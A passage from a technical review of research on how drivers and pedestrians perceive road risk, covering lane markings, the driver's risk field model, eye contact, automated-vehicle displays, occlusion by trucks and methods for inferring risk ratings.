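All three pairs with and without a centre line differ in the same direction, so the line probably has a real effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The evidence for edge lines is weak. Width also complicates the overall comparison, because the roads with more paint were generally wider, and New Zealand guidelines recommend edge lines only on roads at least 6.6 m wide. A study of the same roads before and after painting would give better evidence, and Burdett and Nicholson had one under way.

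Burdett and Nicholson didn't collect ratings, so the higher speeds don't prove that the lines made people feel safer. They acknowledge that drivers may feel more at risk without lines, but drivers may instead recognise a marked road as one where people drive fast. A line also makes it easier for drivers to see where the road goes and keep their position in the lane, which would allow them to drive faster at the same perceived risk.

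Wide centre lines seem able to make one stretch of road feel slightly riskier and still leave drivers less prepared for the next. They raised ratings and lowered speeds in the simulator, and the engineering firm Beca (2014) mentions a small test that also found a slight rise in perceived risk. Charlton and Starkey suggest that the lines' novelty, and the narrower lanes that usually go with them, may explain the effect. But in another experiment that Charlton describes, 50 drivers left a simulated motorway for an ordinary rural road and then met a bend with an advisory speed of 55 km/h. Those who had been driving beside a dashed white line braked sooner for the bend, and took it more slowly, than those who had been driving beside a wide centre line. Drivers may have taken the wide line as a sign that the road was still of a high standard.

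### The driver's risk field

Most features that raise risk ratings on an empty road make it easier for the driver to end up somewhere they don't want to be. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) quantifies this idea with the driver's risk field. The model starts from an older theory by Näätänen and Summala, in which perceived risk is the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. The field represents the probability, and a map of the scene represents the consequences.

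The first step is to predict the car's path. If the driver holds the steering wheel still, the car follows a circle:

Turning radius = wheelbase ÷ tan(steering angle)

When the wheels are straight, the path is a straight line. The field extends along this path as far as the car will travel in a fixed look-ahead time. This time was 3.5 seconds in the fitted model, so the field is 70 m long at 20 m/s.

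Next, the field needs a height at each point along the path. It is greatest at the car and falls to zero at the far end:

Height = p × (look-ahead distance − distance along path)²

The constant p sets how steeply the field rises towards the car. Halfway along the field, the height is a quarter of the height at the car.

The driver can't be certain of following the predicted path exactly, so the field also spreads sideways in a bell curve. The width of the curve, measured as a standard deviation, grows with distance:

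Width = c + (m + k × steering angle) × distance along path

Here c is a quarter of the car's width, m sets how fast the field widens on a straight road, and k sets how much faster it widens when the driver is steering. The model assigns more risk to sharp bends than to gentle ones because steering movements become less precise as they get larger. k can differ between the inside and the outside of a bend. In the fitted model, the field widens more towards the outside, so the simulated car cuts the corner, as people do.

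The value of the field at any spot is then:

Field = height × e^(−sideways distance² ÷ (2 × width²))

These values can be far above 1, so they are relative weights and not true probabilities.

The cost map divides the scene into a grid and gives each square a number for how bad it would be to end up there. Kolekar and colleagues gave the driver's own lane a cost of 0, the ground outside the lane 500 and another car 2,500. They suggest that a tree might cost 8,000. The last step multiplies the field by the cost in every square and adds up the results:

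Perceived risk = sum of (field × cost) over all squares

For example, a car 2 m wide is travelling straight along the centre of its lane at 20 m/s. With the model's fitted constants (p = 0.0064, m = 0.001, c = 0.5), the field 35 m ahead is 7.84 high and 0.535 m wide. Four spots at that distance contribute very different amounts.

| Spot 35 m ahead | Distance from the path's centre | Field | Cost | Product |
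|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a 3.5 m lane | 1.75 m | 0.037 | 500 | 19 |
| Edge of a 2.5 m lane | 1.25 m | 0.51 | 500 | 256 |
| Near side of a parked car | 1.85 m | 0.020 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Tree | 3 m | 0.000001 | 8,000 | 0.01 |

Narrowing the lane by a metre makes its edge contribute nearly 14 times as much to the modelled risk, although the car would stay in its lane in both cases. The New Zealand drivers also gave narrow lanes high ratings. The tree contributes almost nothing, despite the high cost assigned to it, because the field is close to zero 3 m from the path. That could explain why drivers overlook poles even if they take some account of consequences. But the explanation depends on how wide the field is. Later research fitted a wider field to driving on a test track, and with those constants the tree's position would be weighted more than half as heavily as the edge of a 3.5 m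 lane.

In the model, doubling the speed doubles the length of the field and quadruples its height at the car, so the total along a straight road rises at least eightfold. Plotted against speed, this total looks almost flat at low speeds and steep at high ones, much like the ratings in Lewis-Evans's speed experiment.

In this paper, Kolekar and colleagues connected the model to a simulated driver that tries to reach a preferred speed while keeping the calculated risk below a limit. They did not test the model on ratings. The simulated driver slowed down for narrow lanes and sharp bends, and moved away from a row of cars parked beside the lane. When there were cars on both sides, moving over didn't help, so it slowed down instead. In an experiment by Dunning and colleagues, people likewise steered away from water on one side and drove more slowly with water on both sides.

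These comparisons check only the direction of each effect, not its size. Kolekar and colleagues also set the model's constants from a single volunteer, who drove ten laps normally and ten faster. A good match with several published studies is still impressive for a model with so few constants, but it shows only that the calculated risk can produce realistic driving, not that it equals the risk drivers feel.

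A known fault of the model is that it counts the extra tarmac at intersections as safe ground, so the calculated risk falls and the simulated driver speeds up. People usually slow down there in case something comes. Kolekar and colleagues propose correcting the fault by adding an artificial penalty to intersections.

### Obstacles beside the car's path

The idea that the field is wider than the car came from an obstacle experiment in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), whose ratings He and colleagues later used to test PCAD. Eight people drove a simulated car 1.8 m wide, and each faced 308 sudden obstacles. The obstacle was a low, flat object, 25 cm wide and 15 m long, that appeared between 25 and 175 m ahead at one of 11 sideways positions.

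Only seven of the 77 obstacle positions were in the car's path. At the other 70, a driver who kept straight would have missed the obstacle by 22 cm to about 1 m. The researchers did not tell the drivers this. As soon as the obstacle appeared, drivers said how much steering they thought they needed, and the simulator recorded how far they turned the wheel in the first second.

All eight drivers gave ratings above zero to obstacles outside the car's path and steered in response to them. Ratings and steering fell smoothly the further the obstacle was to the side, and a bell curve explained 77 per cent of the variation in ratings and 69 per cent in steering. Both also fell the further ahead the obstacle appeared. The average correlation between a driver's ratings and steering was 0.86. Drivers sometimes reported that they needed to steer but did not steer within the second, so a rating can reflect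 a concern too slight to act on.

The drivers' caution is reasonable, at least for the nearest obstacles, because people can't steer perfectly and need some margin beside the car. At the drivers' speed of 25 m/s, a one-degree heading error would close a 22 cm gap in about half a second.

However, asking drivers how much steering they need may have encouraged them to steer, because the question suggests that some steering is appropriate. The experiment also used only one kind of obstacle, so it gives no information about how the severity of a possible collision affects drivers' responses.

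Kolekar and colleagues had expected the field to widen steadily with distance. For most drivers it was shaped more like an hourglass, wide close to the car, narrower in the middle and wide again further off. They attribute the wide part near the car to startle, since an object that suddenly appears 25 m ahead may provoke a swerve before the driver has worked out where it is. In their later driver model, they leave this part out and the field widens steadily, which makes sense for objects that a driver can see coming. The equation for the field's width is therefore based partly on an assumption, not only on the measurements.

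### A kerb and a parked van on a test track

*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the calculated risk matches what people feel. Eight Nissan test drivers each drove five laps of a track in Japan, and on another day sat in the driver's seat for 12 laps while the car drove itself. The track had nine curved sections, two right-angle intersections and a van parked just outside the lane.

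Nissan's safety rules did not allow the drivers to hold a rating device, so they commented aloud on the car's driving and took over whenever they wanted. The researchers counted a section as risky if the driver made a worried comment or took control, so each section has a yes or no rather than a rating on a scale.

In the manual laps, the model's predictions had average correlations of 0.69 with steering and 0.64 with reductions in speed. For the automated laps, Kolekar and colleagues took the highest calculated risk in each section, grouped similar values and worked out how often drivers had found the sections in each group risky. An S-shaped curve fitted to these rates explained 98 per cent of their variation on the bends and 59 per cent at the parked van.

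The 98 per cent figure overstates how well the model would predict one driver's reaction to one bend, because it comes from fitting a curve with four adjustable constants to 14 averages that summarise 855 passes. The result for the van is based on only eight averages from 95 passes, but it suggests that an object outside the lane can worry people.

The drivers' comments show that the model's calculated risk reflected how close the automated car was to the kerb. Words such as "close" and "near", together with mentions of the left-hand side, appeared 105 times in the worried comments, and words for the kerb appeared 37 times. The calculated risk was high in two sections where the car ran close to the kerb, one of them only a gentle curve. It was low in the sharpest bend on the track because the car slowed down there.

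Time to lane crossing, a simpler measure, could capture some of this. It is the time until a car leaves its lane if it keeps its present speed and steering. It uses the position of the lane edge as well as the car's motion, so it is not purely kinematic. But Kolekar and colleagues point out that it treats every edge alike, whether a kerb or an empty oncoming lane lies beyond it. In their cost map, the ground beyond the road had twice the cost of the oncoming lane. They did not calculate time to lane crossing for the same laps, so how much the cost map improves on it is unknown.

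The results at the intersections were inconclusive. The calculated risk never rose above 1,000 there, compared with up to 3,500 on the curves, yet five of the eight drivers made worried comments or took over at these low values. The map contained only the physical layout of the track, and Kolekar and colleagues note that people slow down at an intersection because they anticipate traffic.

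## Other road users' signals, expected moves and hidden hazards

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. People watching traffic rarely assume that they will. They look for signs of what each road user will do next, such as a flashing indicator or a turned head, and for anything that could be hiding another car, such as a truck. Their risk ratings can therefore change even when nobody's speed or direction does.

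### Two cars and one indicator

Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle lane of a motorway. Two cars are 40 m ahead, one in each neighbouring lane, both travelling at 20 m/s. Their trajectories are identical, but the car on the left has just started indicating to move into the middle lane.

Neither car is on a collision course with the driver, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero for both. PCAD allows for unexpected movements, but it also gives the two cars the same score because it applies the same uncertainty to both.

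If the indicating car crosses the line two seconds later without changing speed, a driver who responds one second after the indicator comes on has 30 m in which to lose 10 m/s of closing speed. If the other car does the same, a driver who notices only when it crosses the line and takes a second to respond has only 10 m.

| | Indicating | Not indicating |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision now | infinite | infinite |
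| Required deceleration now | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Assumed chance that the car moves over | 60% | 2% |
| Required deceleration if it does | 1.7 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Chance × required deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |

The chances are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably find the indicating car much riskier. A signal may not raise every rating, though, because it makes the move more likely but also less dangerous, by giving the driver who sees it time to prepare. A rater will worry about the car on the left if they think about the most likely trouble, but may worry more about the car on the right if they think about the worst case.

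To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to show people the same motion with and without the signal and ask for risk ratings. Wessels and Oberfeld's experiment with a light around the windscreen came close to this, but participants estimated arrival times rather than rating risk. Experiments on drivers' gaze come closer to measuring perceived risk, though they can't show how much an indicator or a brake light would change a rating.

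### A driver's gaze

Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, showed 1,835 people simulated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h, seen from the kerb. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In 11 of the 13 videos, the car braked gently, stood still for 5.3 seconds and drove off again. These 11 videos differed only in whether and when the driver turned to look at the pedestrian, so TTC was the same in all of them at every moment.

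Eye contact raised the percentage of key presses from 31 to 50. The driver turning towards or away from the pedestrian had a stronger effect than continuously looking or not looking, but the car's motion mattered more than the driver's gaze.

The key presses measured how safe people felt it was to cross, which is not quite the same as a risk rating. The effect may also be smaller in real traffic. The instructions mentioned eye contact, and after every video participants were asked whether the driver had made it. The zoomed-in view made the driver easier to see. Onkhar and colleagues also chose a low speed because they expected eye contact to matter more when a car moves slowly.

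On real streets, pedestrians often can't see where a driver is looking. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), 235 of 357 people said they usually seek eye contact with drivers when they cross. But in the experiment that followed, participants could not detect the driver's gaze in 87 per cent of instances. The belief in eye contact may be popular because pedestrians look towards the windscreen, see the car slow down and conclude that the driver responded to their look.

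Feeling safer also doesn't always make people cross sooner. Onkhar and colleagues describe a study by Faas, Stange and Baumann in which 65 pedestrians felt safer in front of a driver who made eye contact than in front of one reading a newspaper, but the times at which they started to cross did not differ significantly. In another study, which used pictures of an intersection from a cyclist's viewpoint, a driver's eye contact had no effect on the quick go-or-stop decisions of 1,260 people. In a second experiment, 1,086 participants also rated features of the vehicle, and eye contact made them more willing to go. Gaze may affect people's judgements mainly when the task gives them a reason to look for it.

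*Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) likewise found no significant relation between eye contact and either distance or TTC when pedestrians encountered an automated vehicle. This result concerns behaviour, so it does not show whether eye contact made the pedestrians feel safer.

### When a pedestrian looks at the driver

Eye contact seems to have the opposite effect on people who take the driver's point of view. In *The identification of factors affecting drivers' perceived risk in pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, each participant watched 35 of 86 dashcam clips from Toronto. Participants rated the risk higher when they thought the pedestrian had made eye contact.

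A pedestrian's look tells a driver that the pedestrian has probably seen the car, which should lower perceived risk, but it also suggests that the pedestrian wants to cross, which should raise it. The thesis cites earlier research in which 80 per cent of pedestrians' head movements towards approaching vehicles came before a crossing.

The Toronto result is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the look itself raised the ratings. Viewers may have been responding to people at the kerb who were about to step out, whether or not they looked. Some evidence suggests that drivers interpret a look as a wish to cross, though. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully automated vehicles* cites a study in which drivers approached a crossing faster, and slowed down less gradually, when pedestrians did not make eye contact. That study recorded drivers'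 behaviour but didn't collect ratings.

### What makes a driver stop

Researchers can also infer what worries drivers from how they respond. Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026), in *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, present RAID, a dataset of 4,691 video clips recorded from a car in the San Francisco Bay Area. The clips average seven seconds, and each shows one thing that made the driver stop or leave the intended path.

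Two experienced drivers labelled the clips, and an expert at the researchers' company reviewed their work. The labels covered:

- the driver's intended manoeuvre, which was to turn left, turn right or go straight on
- the road layout
- the object that influenced the driver most, in one of ten categories such as a crossing pedestrian or a vehicle cutting in
- the driver's response, recorded as continuing or as stopping or deviating

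Agreement between the labellers was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. They did not judge how dangerous a scene felt, so this figure is not comparable with the reliability of risk ratings. They could also see the car stop and read its speed on the video, which must have made the cause of the stop easier to identify. And stopping does not always indicate perceived risk. Traffic lights and stop signs count as risk objects in RAID, but drivers stop at them because the law requires it.

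RAID's categories, such as "cut-in" and "jaywalking", describe other road users' actions, and it has no separate label for their intentions. The dataset therefore can't show how much a driver's guess about those intentions matters.

Agarwal and colleagues used the clips to train a model that predicts whether the driver will continue. To find the risk object, they removed each road user or traffic control from the model's input in turn and chose the one whose removal gave the highest confidence that the driver would have continued. They then tested whether also training the model to predict the driver's intended manoeuvre improved its performance. It probably would, because a pedestrian crossing a side road matters much more to a driver about to turn into that road than to one going straight on.

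| Risk object | Accuracy without manoeuvre | Accuracy with manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 27.4% | 54.6% |
| Jaywalker | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 27.7% | 38.6% |
| Crossing vehicle | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| Traffic light | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Stop sign | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Car blocking the lane | 34.5% | 11.7% |
| Average | 19.3% | 22.1% |

Picking an object at random gives 7 per cent. The scores are low partly because the model must also locate the object precisely in the image. The overall gain comes entirely from congestion, and without that category the average falls slightly, from 18.1 to 17.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the labels cause the sharp drop for blocked lanes, because a driver who swerves around a parked truck appears to be turning but the manoeuvre is labelled "straight on".

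The evidence on pedestrians' attention is weaker. In 695 of the scenarios, labellers marked each pedestrian as looking at the car, not looking or unclear. Agarwal and colleagues then combined the model's risk score with a score for looking:

Combined risk = (risk score + 1 − looking score) ÷ 2

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a jaywalker with a risk score of 0.8 gets a combined score of 0.45 when clearly looking (0.9) and 0.85 when clearly not looking (0.1). The formula therefore treats attentive pedestrians as less risky, which the researchers illustrate with two example scenes but do not test. Equal weighting also oddly gives a score of 0.5 to someone who has no influence on the driver and is not looking at the car, which is higher than the attentive jaywalker's score. The Toronto ratings suggest that people may even rate attentive pedestrians as riskier.

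### A car hidden behind a truck

A computer with access to every trajectory can calculate an indicator for a hidden vehicle that the person at risk can't see. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in virtual reality in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*. Fifty-four people aged 20 to 29 crossed a two-lane, one-way road. In the near lane, two automated trucks or two automated cars approached and stopped. An automated car in the far lane then either stopped too or drove on. After each crossing, participants rated the danger in each lane from 1 to 10.

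Trucks in the near lane raised the ratings by 3.0 points compared with cars, and rain raised them by another point. But in dry weather, people crossed in front of trucks with a larger safety margin than in front of cars, by the researchers' measure, and rain removed this difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that people found the trucks threatening and so crossed more cautiously, but did not fully allow for how much longer a truck takes to stop on a wet road.

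That may be true, but the measure of the margin is doubtful. The paper gives it as:

Deceleration to safety time = vehicle's initial speed ÷ (actual deceleration × (time the pedestrian leaves − time the vehicle would arrive))

Negative values mean that the pedestrian leaves before the vehicle would arrive, and Ye and colleagues treat lower values as safer. If a car approaches at 50 km/h and brakes at the rate they set for dry roads, a pedestrian who leaves two seconds early scores −0.8 and one who leaves one second early scores −1.6, so the smaller margin counts as safer. Trucks brake more gently, so a two-second margin in front of a truck scores −1.3 and counts as safer than the same margin in front of a car. Part of the apparent gap between felt and measured risk in the near lane could therefore come from the formula.

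For the far lane, the researchers used a measure that is easier to trust, comparing how long the pedestrian and the car would each take to reach the point where their paths crossed. Trucks in the near lane reduced the pedestrian's time advantage over the far car by 1.5 seconds. About 0.4 seconds of this came from people reaching the far lane later after crossing in front of trucks. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.1 seconds to the blocked view. This is plausible, but they calculated the figure by subtraction, so it could include any other effect of trucks on how people crossed.

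Trucks raised felt risk in the far lane by 1.0 point, so ratings and measurements changed in the same direction. However, the trucks raised ratings three times as much in the near lane, where people could see them. In the far lane, rain and a car that did not yield also raised ratings, by 0.4 and 0.8 points, without significantly changing the measured time advantage.

The far car displayed either "Vehicle yielding" or "Vehicle non-yielding", and its behavior always matched the message. The 0.8 points therefore combine the effects of the message and the car's motion.

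The researchers also tested three warnings in the situation they considered most dangerous, with trucks, rain and a far car that did not stop. One was a three-second alarm. The other two displayed "Caution blind spot", one on the truck and the other on the road in front of the far car.

| Warning | Added felt risk, near lane | Added felt risk, far lane | Added time advantage, far lane |
|---|---|---|---|
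| Alarm | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | No significant change |
| Message on the truck | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | No significant change |
| Message projected on the road | 0.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.26 s |

All three warnings made people feel more at risk, but only the one that pointed to the danger was followed by a larger measured margin in the far lane. The increase was about a sixth of the reduction caused by the trucks. This finding is tentative because the researchers tested several warnings and measures, and the result (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a safety message by how much it raises risk ratings, since the alarm clearly raised them without detectably improving safety.

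### When "Walk" applies to only one lane

Displays can also make people less careful. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside. Forty-five people crossed a two-lane virtual road with a stream of slow automated cars in each lane. The cars displayed nothing, gave an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop") or described their own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving").

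Participants rated their mental workload after each crossing, but not how much risk they felt. The experiment therefore shows how the displays affected behaviour and measured safety, but gives only indirect evidence on perceived risk.

The average post-encroachment time in the near lane was 2.63 seconds without displays and between 1.21 and 2.01 seconds with them, depending on the combination. When cars in only one lane had displays, people waited about 8 to 9 seconds before crossing, instead of 12. When cars in both lanes had them, people waited longer, 13 to 15 seconds, but still crossed with smaller margins than without displays.

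The cars' displays misled people most when a car in the far lane was yielding and a car in the near lane was not. A "Walk" message on the far car was correct for the far lane, but a pedestrian who acted on it at once would step in front of the near car. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if the time they spent looking at the near cars and the time they waited were both unusually short compared with crossings where the far car had no display.

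| Near car, not yielding | Misled when the far car showed "Walk" | Misled when the far car showed "Braking" |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 53% | 11% |
| "Stop" | 47% | 11% |
| "Driving" | 9% | 7% |

"Braking" probably misled fewer people because it describes one car, whereas "Walk" sounds like permission to cross the whole road. It is harder to explain why "Stop" on the near car gave so little protection when "Driving" gave a lot. Each percentage comes from only 45 crossings, but the difference between 21 and 4 misled people is too large to dismiss as chance.

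Misled pedestrians had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane, with other factors held constant. The researchers defined a serious conflict as a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds. Conflicts were also more common among people who said they trusted automated vehicles or their displays more. When the two lanes behaved differently, the instructions misled participants most, yet participants rated them as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions.

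These results also show that a signal can affect a kinematic indicator indirectly. The "Walk" message influenced when people stepped out, and therefore the post-encroachment time, although the message itself was not part of that calculation. An indicator calculated before anyone moved would not have reflected this effect.

### Models that expect mistakes

An experienced passenger may worry about a motorcyclist who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. Neither TTC nor PCAD accounts for what a particular rider has failed to see.

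Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, include three kinds of mistake. A driver or rider may overlook another road user, misjudge their speed or predict the wrong move, such as expecting a car to change lanes when it will not. For a misjudged speed, they use:

Perceived speed = actual speed + error × offset

The error runs from 0 to 1, and the offset in their simulations was −4 m/s. Suppose the motorcyclist is travelling at 20 m/s and a car 20 m behind in the next lane is travelling at 24 m/s. With an error of 1, the rider thinks that the car is also travelling at 20 m/s and that the gap is constant. If the rider moves into that lane without speeding up, the real TTC is five seconds.

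The model first predicts what the rider would do given the mistaken view of the traffic. It then applies that behaviour to the real scene and calculates the probability of a collision, giving less weight to collisions further in the future. It can therefore warn of a dangerous move before the rider makes it.

Puphal and colleagues simulated six kinds of encounter and compared the model's warnings with those from one that ignored mistakes. When the driver or rider had made a mistake, warnings came 1.55 seconds earlier on average with settings for a defensive driver and 1.07 seconds earlier with settings for a normal one. With settings for a confident driver, they came 0.24 seconds later, but the model avoided false alarms in 28 per cent of the simulated cases.

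These gains result partly from the study's design. The researchers chose the defensive settings to give earlier warnings after a mistake, and the confident settings to produce fewer false alarms. They also assumed that sensors could detect each mistake perfectly.

More importantly for risk ratings, the model covers only mistakes by the person receiving the warning and predicts that all other vehicles will keep a constant velocity. To represent a passenger's worry about someone else's mistake, it would have to apply the same steps to the other driver, whose attention is much harder to observe. Puphal and colleagues did not compare the model's output with risk ratings, so it is not known whether it would predict perceived risk better than TTC.

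## How timing, rating method and the rater change a rating

Time-to-collision (TTC) changes from moment to moment, but most researchers collect a single rating for a whole clip, so a rater has to sum up several seconds in one number. Two people may also use the same scale differently. Some of the gap between ratings and indicators could therefore come from the rating process itself.

### One number for six seconds

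The motorway study by He and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out what such a number hides. It used 105 scripted events of four types:

- a leader brakes hard in front of the automated car
- a vehicle merges in front of it and then brakes
- a vehicle in the next lane moves towards it
- the automated car itself merges into dense traffic

Each of the 2,164 participants watched 16 events, split into five or six clips, and rated every clip, giving 84 ratings. The 141,628 ratings in the analysis came from 236 hours of viewing, but only 55 minutes of unique footage.

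If everyone gave 84 ratings, He and colleagues collected about 182,000 and dropped 22 per cent of them. They removed a person's ratings of an event whenever these correlated at less than 0.3 with the group's average pattern. This excludes ratings from people who weren't paying attention, but also from people who found a different moment the most worrying. The remaining ratings therefore show more agreement than the participants had.

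The point in the event at which a clip was taken affected ratings more than anything else the researchers varied. Its eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.44 for events in which the lead vehicle braked and 0.57 for events in which a merging vehicle braked. Eta squared was 0.32 and 0.17 for the starting distance between the vehicles, and only 0.006 and 0.002 for how hard the other vehicle braked, even though braking ranged from 2 to 8 m/s². Including clips in which nobody braked dilutes the effect of braking. Still, the importance of distance fits Kondoh's finding that people feel at risk when they follow closely, even if they aren't closing in.

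### From clip scores to a curve

Participants rated the most dangerous moment of each clip, so a rating does not show when that moment came or how long the danger lasted. To estimate this, He and colleagues assumed that perceived risk consists of a baseline plus a response to each scripted manoeuvre. A response begins when the script has a vehicle appear, change lanes or brake. Its basic form is:

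Response = weight × s^(α − 1) × e^(−s ÷ β), where s = seconds since the manoeuvre began

The researchers scale the factor multiplied by the weight so that it peaks at 1. With suitable values of α and β, the response rises quickly and fades slowly. They then use a computer to fit the baseline and the weights so that the curve's peak in each clip is close to the participant's rating. If someone rates three clips 2, 6 and 3, and the lead vehicle brakes in the second, the response to braking must lift the curve to about 6 in that clip, then fade enough for the curve to peak near 3 in the third.

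He and colleagues took α and β, which the clip ratings don't determine, from a simulator study in which 25 people squeezed a pressure sensor to report risk continuously. This appears to be the merging experiment used to test PCAD, in which people pressed in a fixed pattern whatever was happening. The shape of the inferred curve may therefore partly reflect how people squeeze a sensor.

The researchers tested the method by reducing nine of the simulator recordings to three clip ratings each and trying to rebuild the original curves. The typical error was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. But they also gave the method each recording's first and last values, which the online ratings don't provide. A small error is also easy to achieve when the curve hardly moves. In one event, the error was only 0.27 points, although the rebuilt curve did not significantly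 match the shape of the original. All nine recordings were of merging vehicles that braked, so the researchers did not test the method this way on the other three types of event.

### Equal peaks, unequal averages

Two clips with nearly the same peak can differ about twofold in average risk.

| Clip | Peak of inferred curve | Average over six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car closely | 5.41 | 5.41 |
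| Leader brakes | 5.11 | 2.78 |

The curve stays level in the first clip but rises suddenly and falls again in the second. Ratings of the worst moment barely differ between the two, but a passenger might find the first much more tiring. TTC would separate the clips in a misleading way, because if the two cars in the first were travelling at the same speed, their TTC was infinite throughout.

The relation between peak and average also varied with the type of event. Among clips rated at about 4, the median of the averages was 3.30 when a vehicle moved towards the automated car from the next lane, but 1.97 when a vehicle merged and braked. He and colleagues say this is consistent with duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moments and ignore how long it lasted. But participants were told to rate the most dangerous moment, so their ratings would show this pattern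 even if they were fully aware of the duration.

The method probably produced some of the flat curves. In events where the lead vehicle braked, the curve was flat in 54 of 135 clips, an average of exactly two per event. The average was the same for events where the automated car merged, and exactly one where a vehicle moved over from the next lane. These round numbers suggest that the flat clips were mostly those with no scripted manoeuvre, for which the method has only a baseline. The twofold difference is therefore a plausible estimate, but it depends on the method's assumptions.

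The lowest time-to-collision in a clip may be a suitable measure to compare with a rating of the worst moment, but it is a poor one for a rating of the whole ride.

Continuous ratings avoid this problem but may lag behind what people feel. In the nine simulator events, pupils widened a median of 0.4 seconds before the inferred curve rose, while heart rate followed it by 2.5 seconds. A delay of 0.4 seconds would matter in a moment-by-moment comparison, because TTC can fall by 0.4 seconds in that time. The evidence for this delay is weak, though, because the estimates for pupils ranged from three seconds before the curve to 2.5 seconds after it, and the match was statistically significant in only four events.

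### A neural network that saw only motion

He and colleagues then tested how well the vehicles' motion alone could predict the curve. They trained a neural network on the current value and five-second average of 18 signals, including distances, speeds, accelerations and required deceleration. They tested the network only on events excluded from its training. For comparison, they fitted PCAD and the driver's risk field to the same training events.

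The network's typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the driver's risk field. He et al. report that the network's average correlation with the curve was 0.81, but their results for individual events average 0.86. The table shows the averages of the individual results.

| Type of event | Network | PCAD | Driver's risk field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
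| Vehicle merges and brakes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Vehicle moves over from next lane | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Automated car merges | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| All events | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

This result limits how much of the gap missing context can explain. The network had no information about signals, lane markings or other drivers' intentions, yet it predicted the curve far better than either formula. In these scenes, the vehicles' motion contained most of the information needed to predict the curve, but the formulas used it poorly. PCAD failed most clearly when the automated car merged, where its predictions were on average unrelated to the curve.

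The comparison somewhat understates how well the driver's risk field performs. It had a larger error than PCAD but a better correlation, so it often matched the timing of changes in perceived risk but not the level. Perceived risk in these events seldom fell to zero. For merging vehicles that braked, the middle third of the curve's values lay between 1.92 and 2.28. Neither formula has a constant for this background level, so either could follow every rise and fall and still be a point or two too low throughout. Adding a constant might remove much of the error.

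He and colleagues also left road edges out of the driver's risk field, so only the other vehicle added to the modelled risk. Their fitting method, a random search through 500 sets of parameter values, may not have found good ones. In one of the four rounds, it chose a look-ahead time of 0.16 seconds, which covers less than 5 m at 100 km/h.

One of the network's advantages is its size, with about 1.04 million adjustable weights compared with seven constants in PCAD and four in the driver's risk field. It was tested on unseen events, which guards against simple memorisation, but those events were variations on the same four scripts as the training events. In a stricter test, one whole type of event was withheld from training. The median error on that type was still only 0.42 to 0.55 points, so the network had learned something that applies across types.

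The network may also have used data from slightly in the future. The paper describes the five-second average in one place as covering the past and in another as centred on the present, which would include the next 2.5 seconds. A passenger doesn't have that information, so a centred average would overstate the network's performance.

The curve is easier to predict than individual people's ratings would be. It averages the responses of 200 to 300 people per event, after the researchers removed those who disagreed most. It also rises when a scripted vehicle changes lanes or brakes, and those manoeuvres change the network's inputs too. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the study's design.

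Context also had little chance to affect the ratings in these scripted events. The researchers varied distances, speeds, braking, sideways movement and how cautiously the automated car drove, but not whether a driver signalled or looked, or what lay beside the road. The network's success shows that, on a motorway with few surprises, a better formula could remove much of the mismatch with people's ratings. This is compatible with the evidence that such contextual details change ratings elsewhere. The researchers did not test TTC, so its error on these events is unknown.

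### Closing cues while risk is rising

He and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs, to examine which inputs the network relied on at each moment. They sorted the inputs into conflict cues, such as closing speed, acceleration and required deceleration, and stability cues, such as distance and each vehicle's own speed.

Conflict cues accounted for 42.5 per cent of the total when perceived risk was medium and steady, and 58.2 per cent when it was medium and rising. When perceived risk was high, their share was 40.0 per cent if risk was steady and 59.1 per cent if it was rising. Stability cues regained importance when risk was falling.

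The researchers interpret this as a change in how the cues are weighted. That is possible, but a formula with fixed weights can produce the same pattern. In Kondoh's formula, (own speed + 5 × closing speed) ÷ gap, closing speed always has a weight of five, but it contributes nothing to the numerator for Car A and 50 of the 80 units, or about 63 per cent, for Car B. Risk usually rises when vehicles start closing, so closing cues would contribute more then even with fixed weights.

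He et al. warn that the shares describe how the network makes its predictions and are not direct evidence about the brain. A stronger test would compare the network with a fixed-weight formula fitted to the same curve and check whether the formula makes larger errors when risk is rising.

### Films, photographs and repeated viewing

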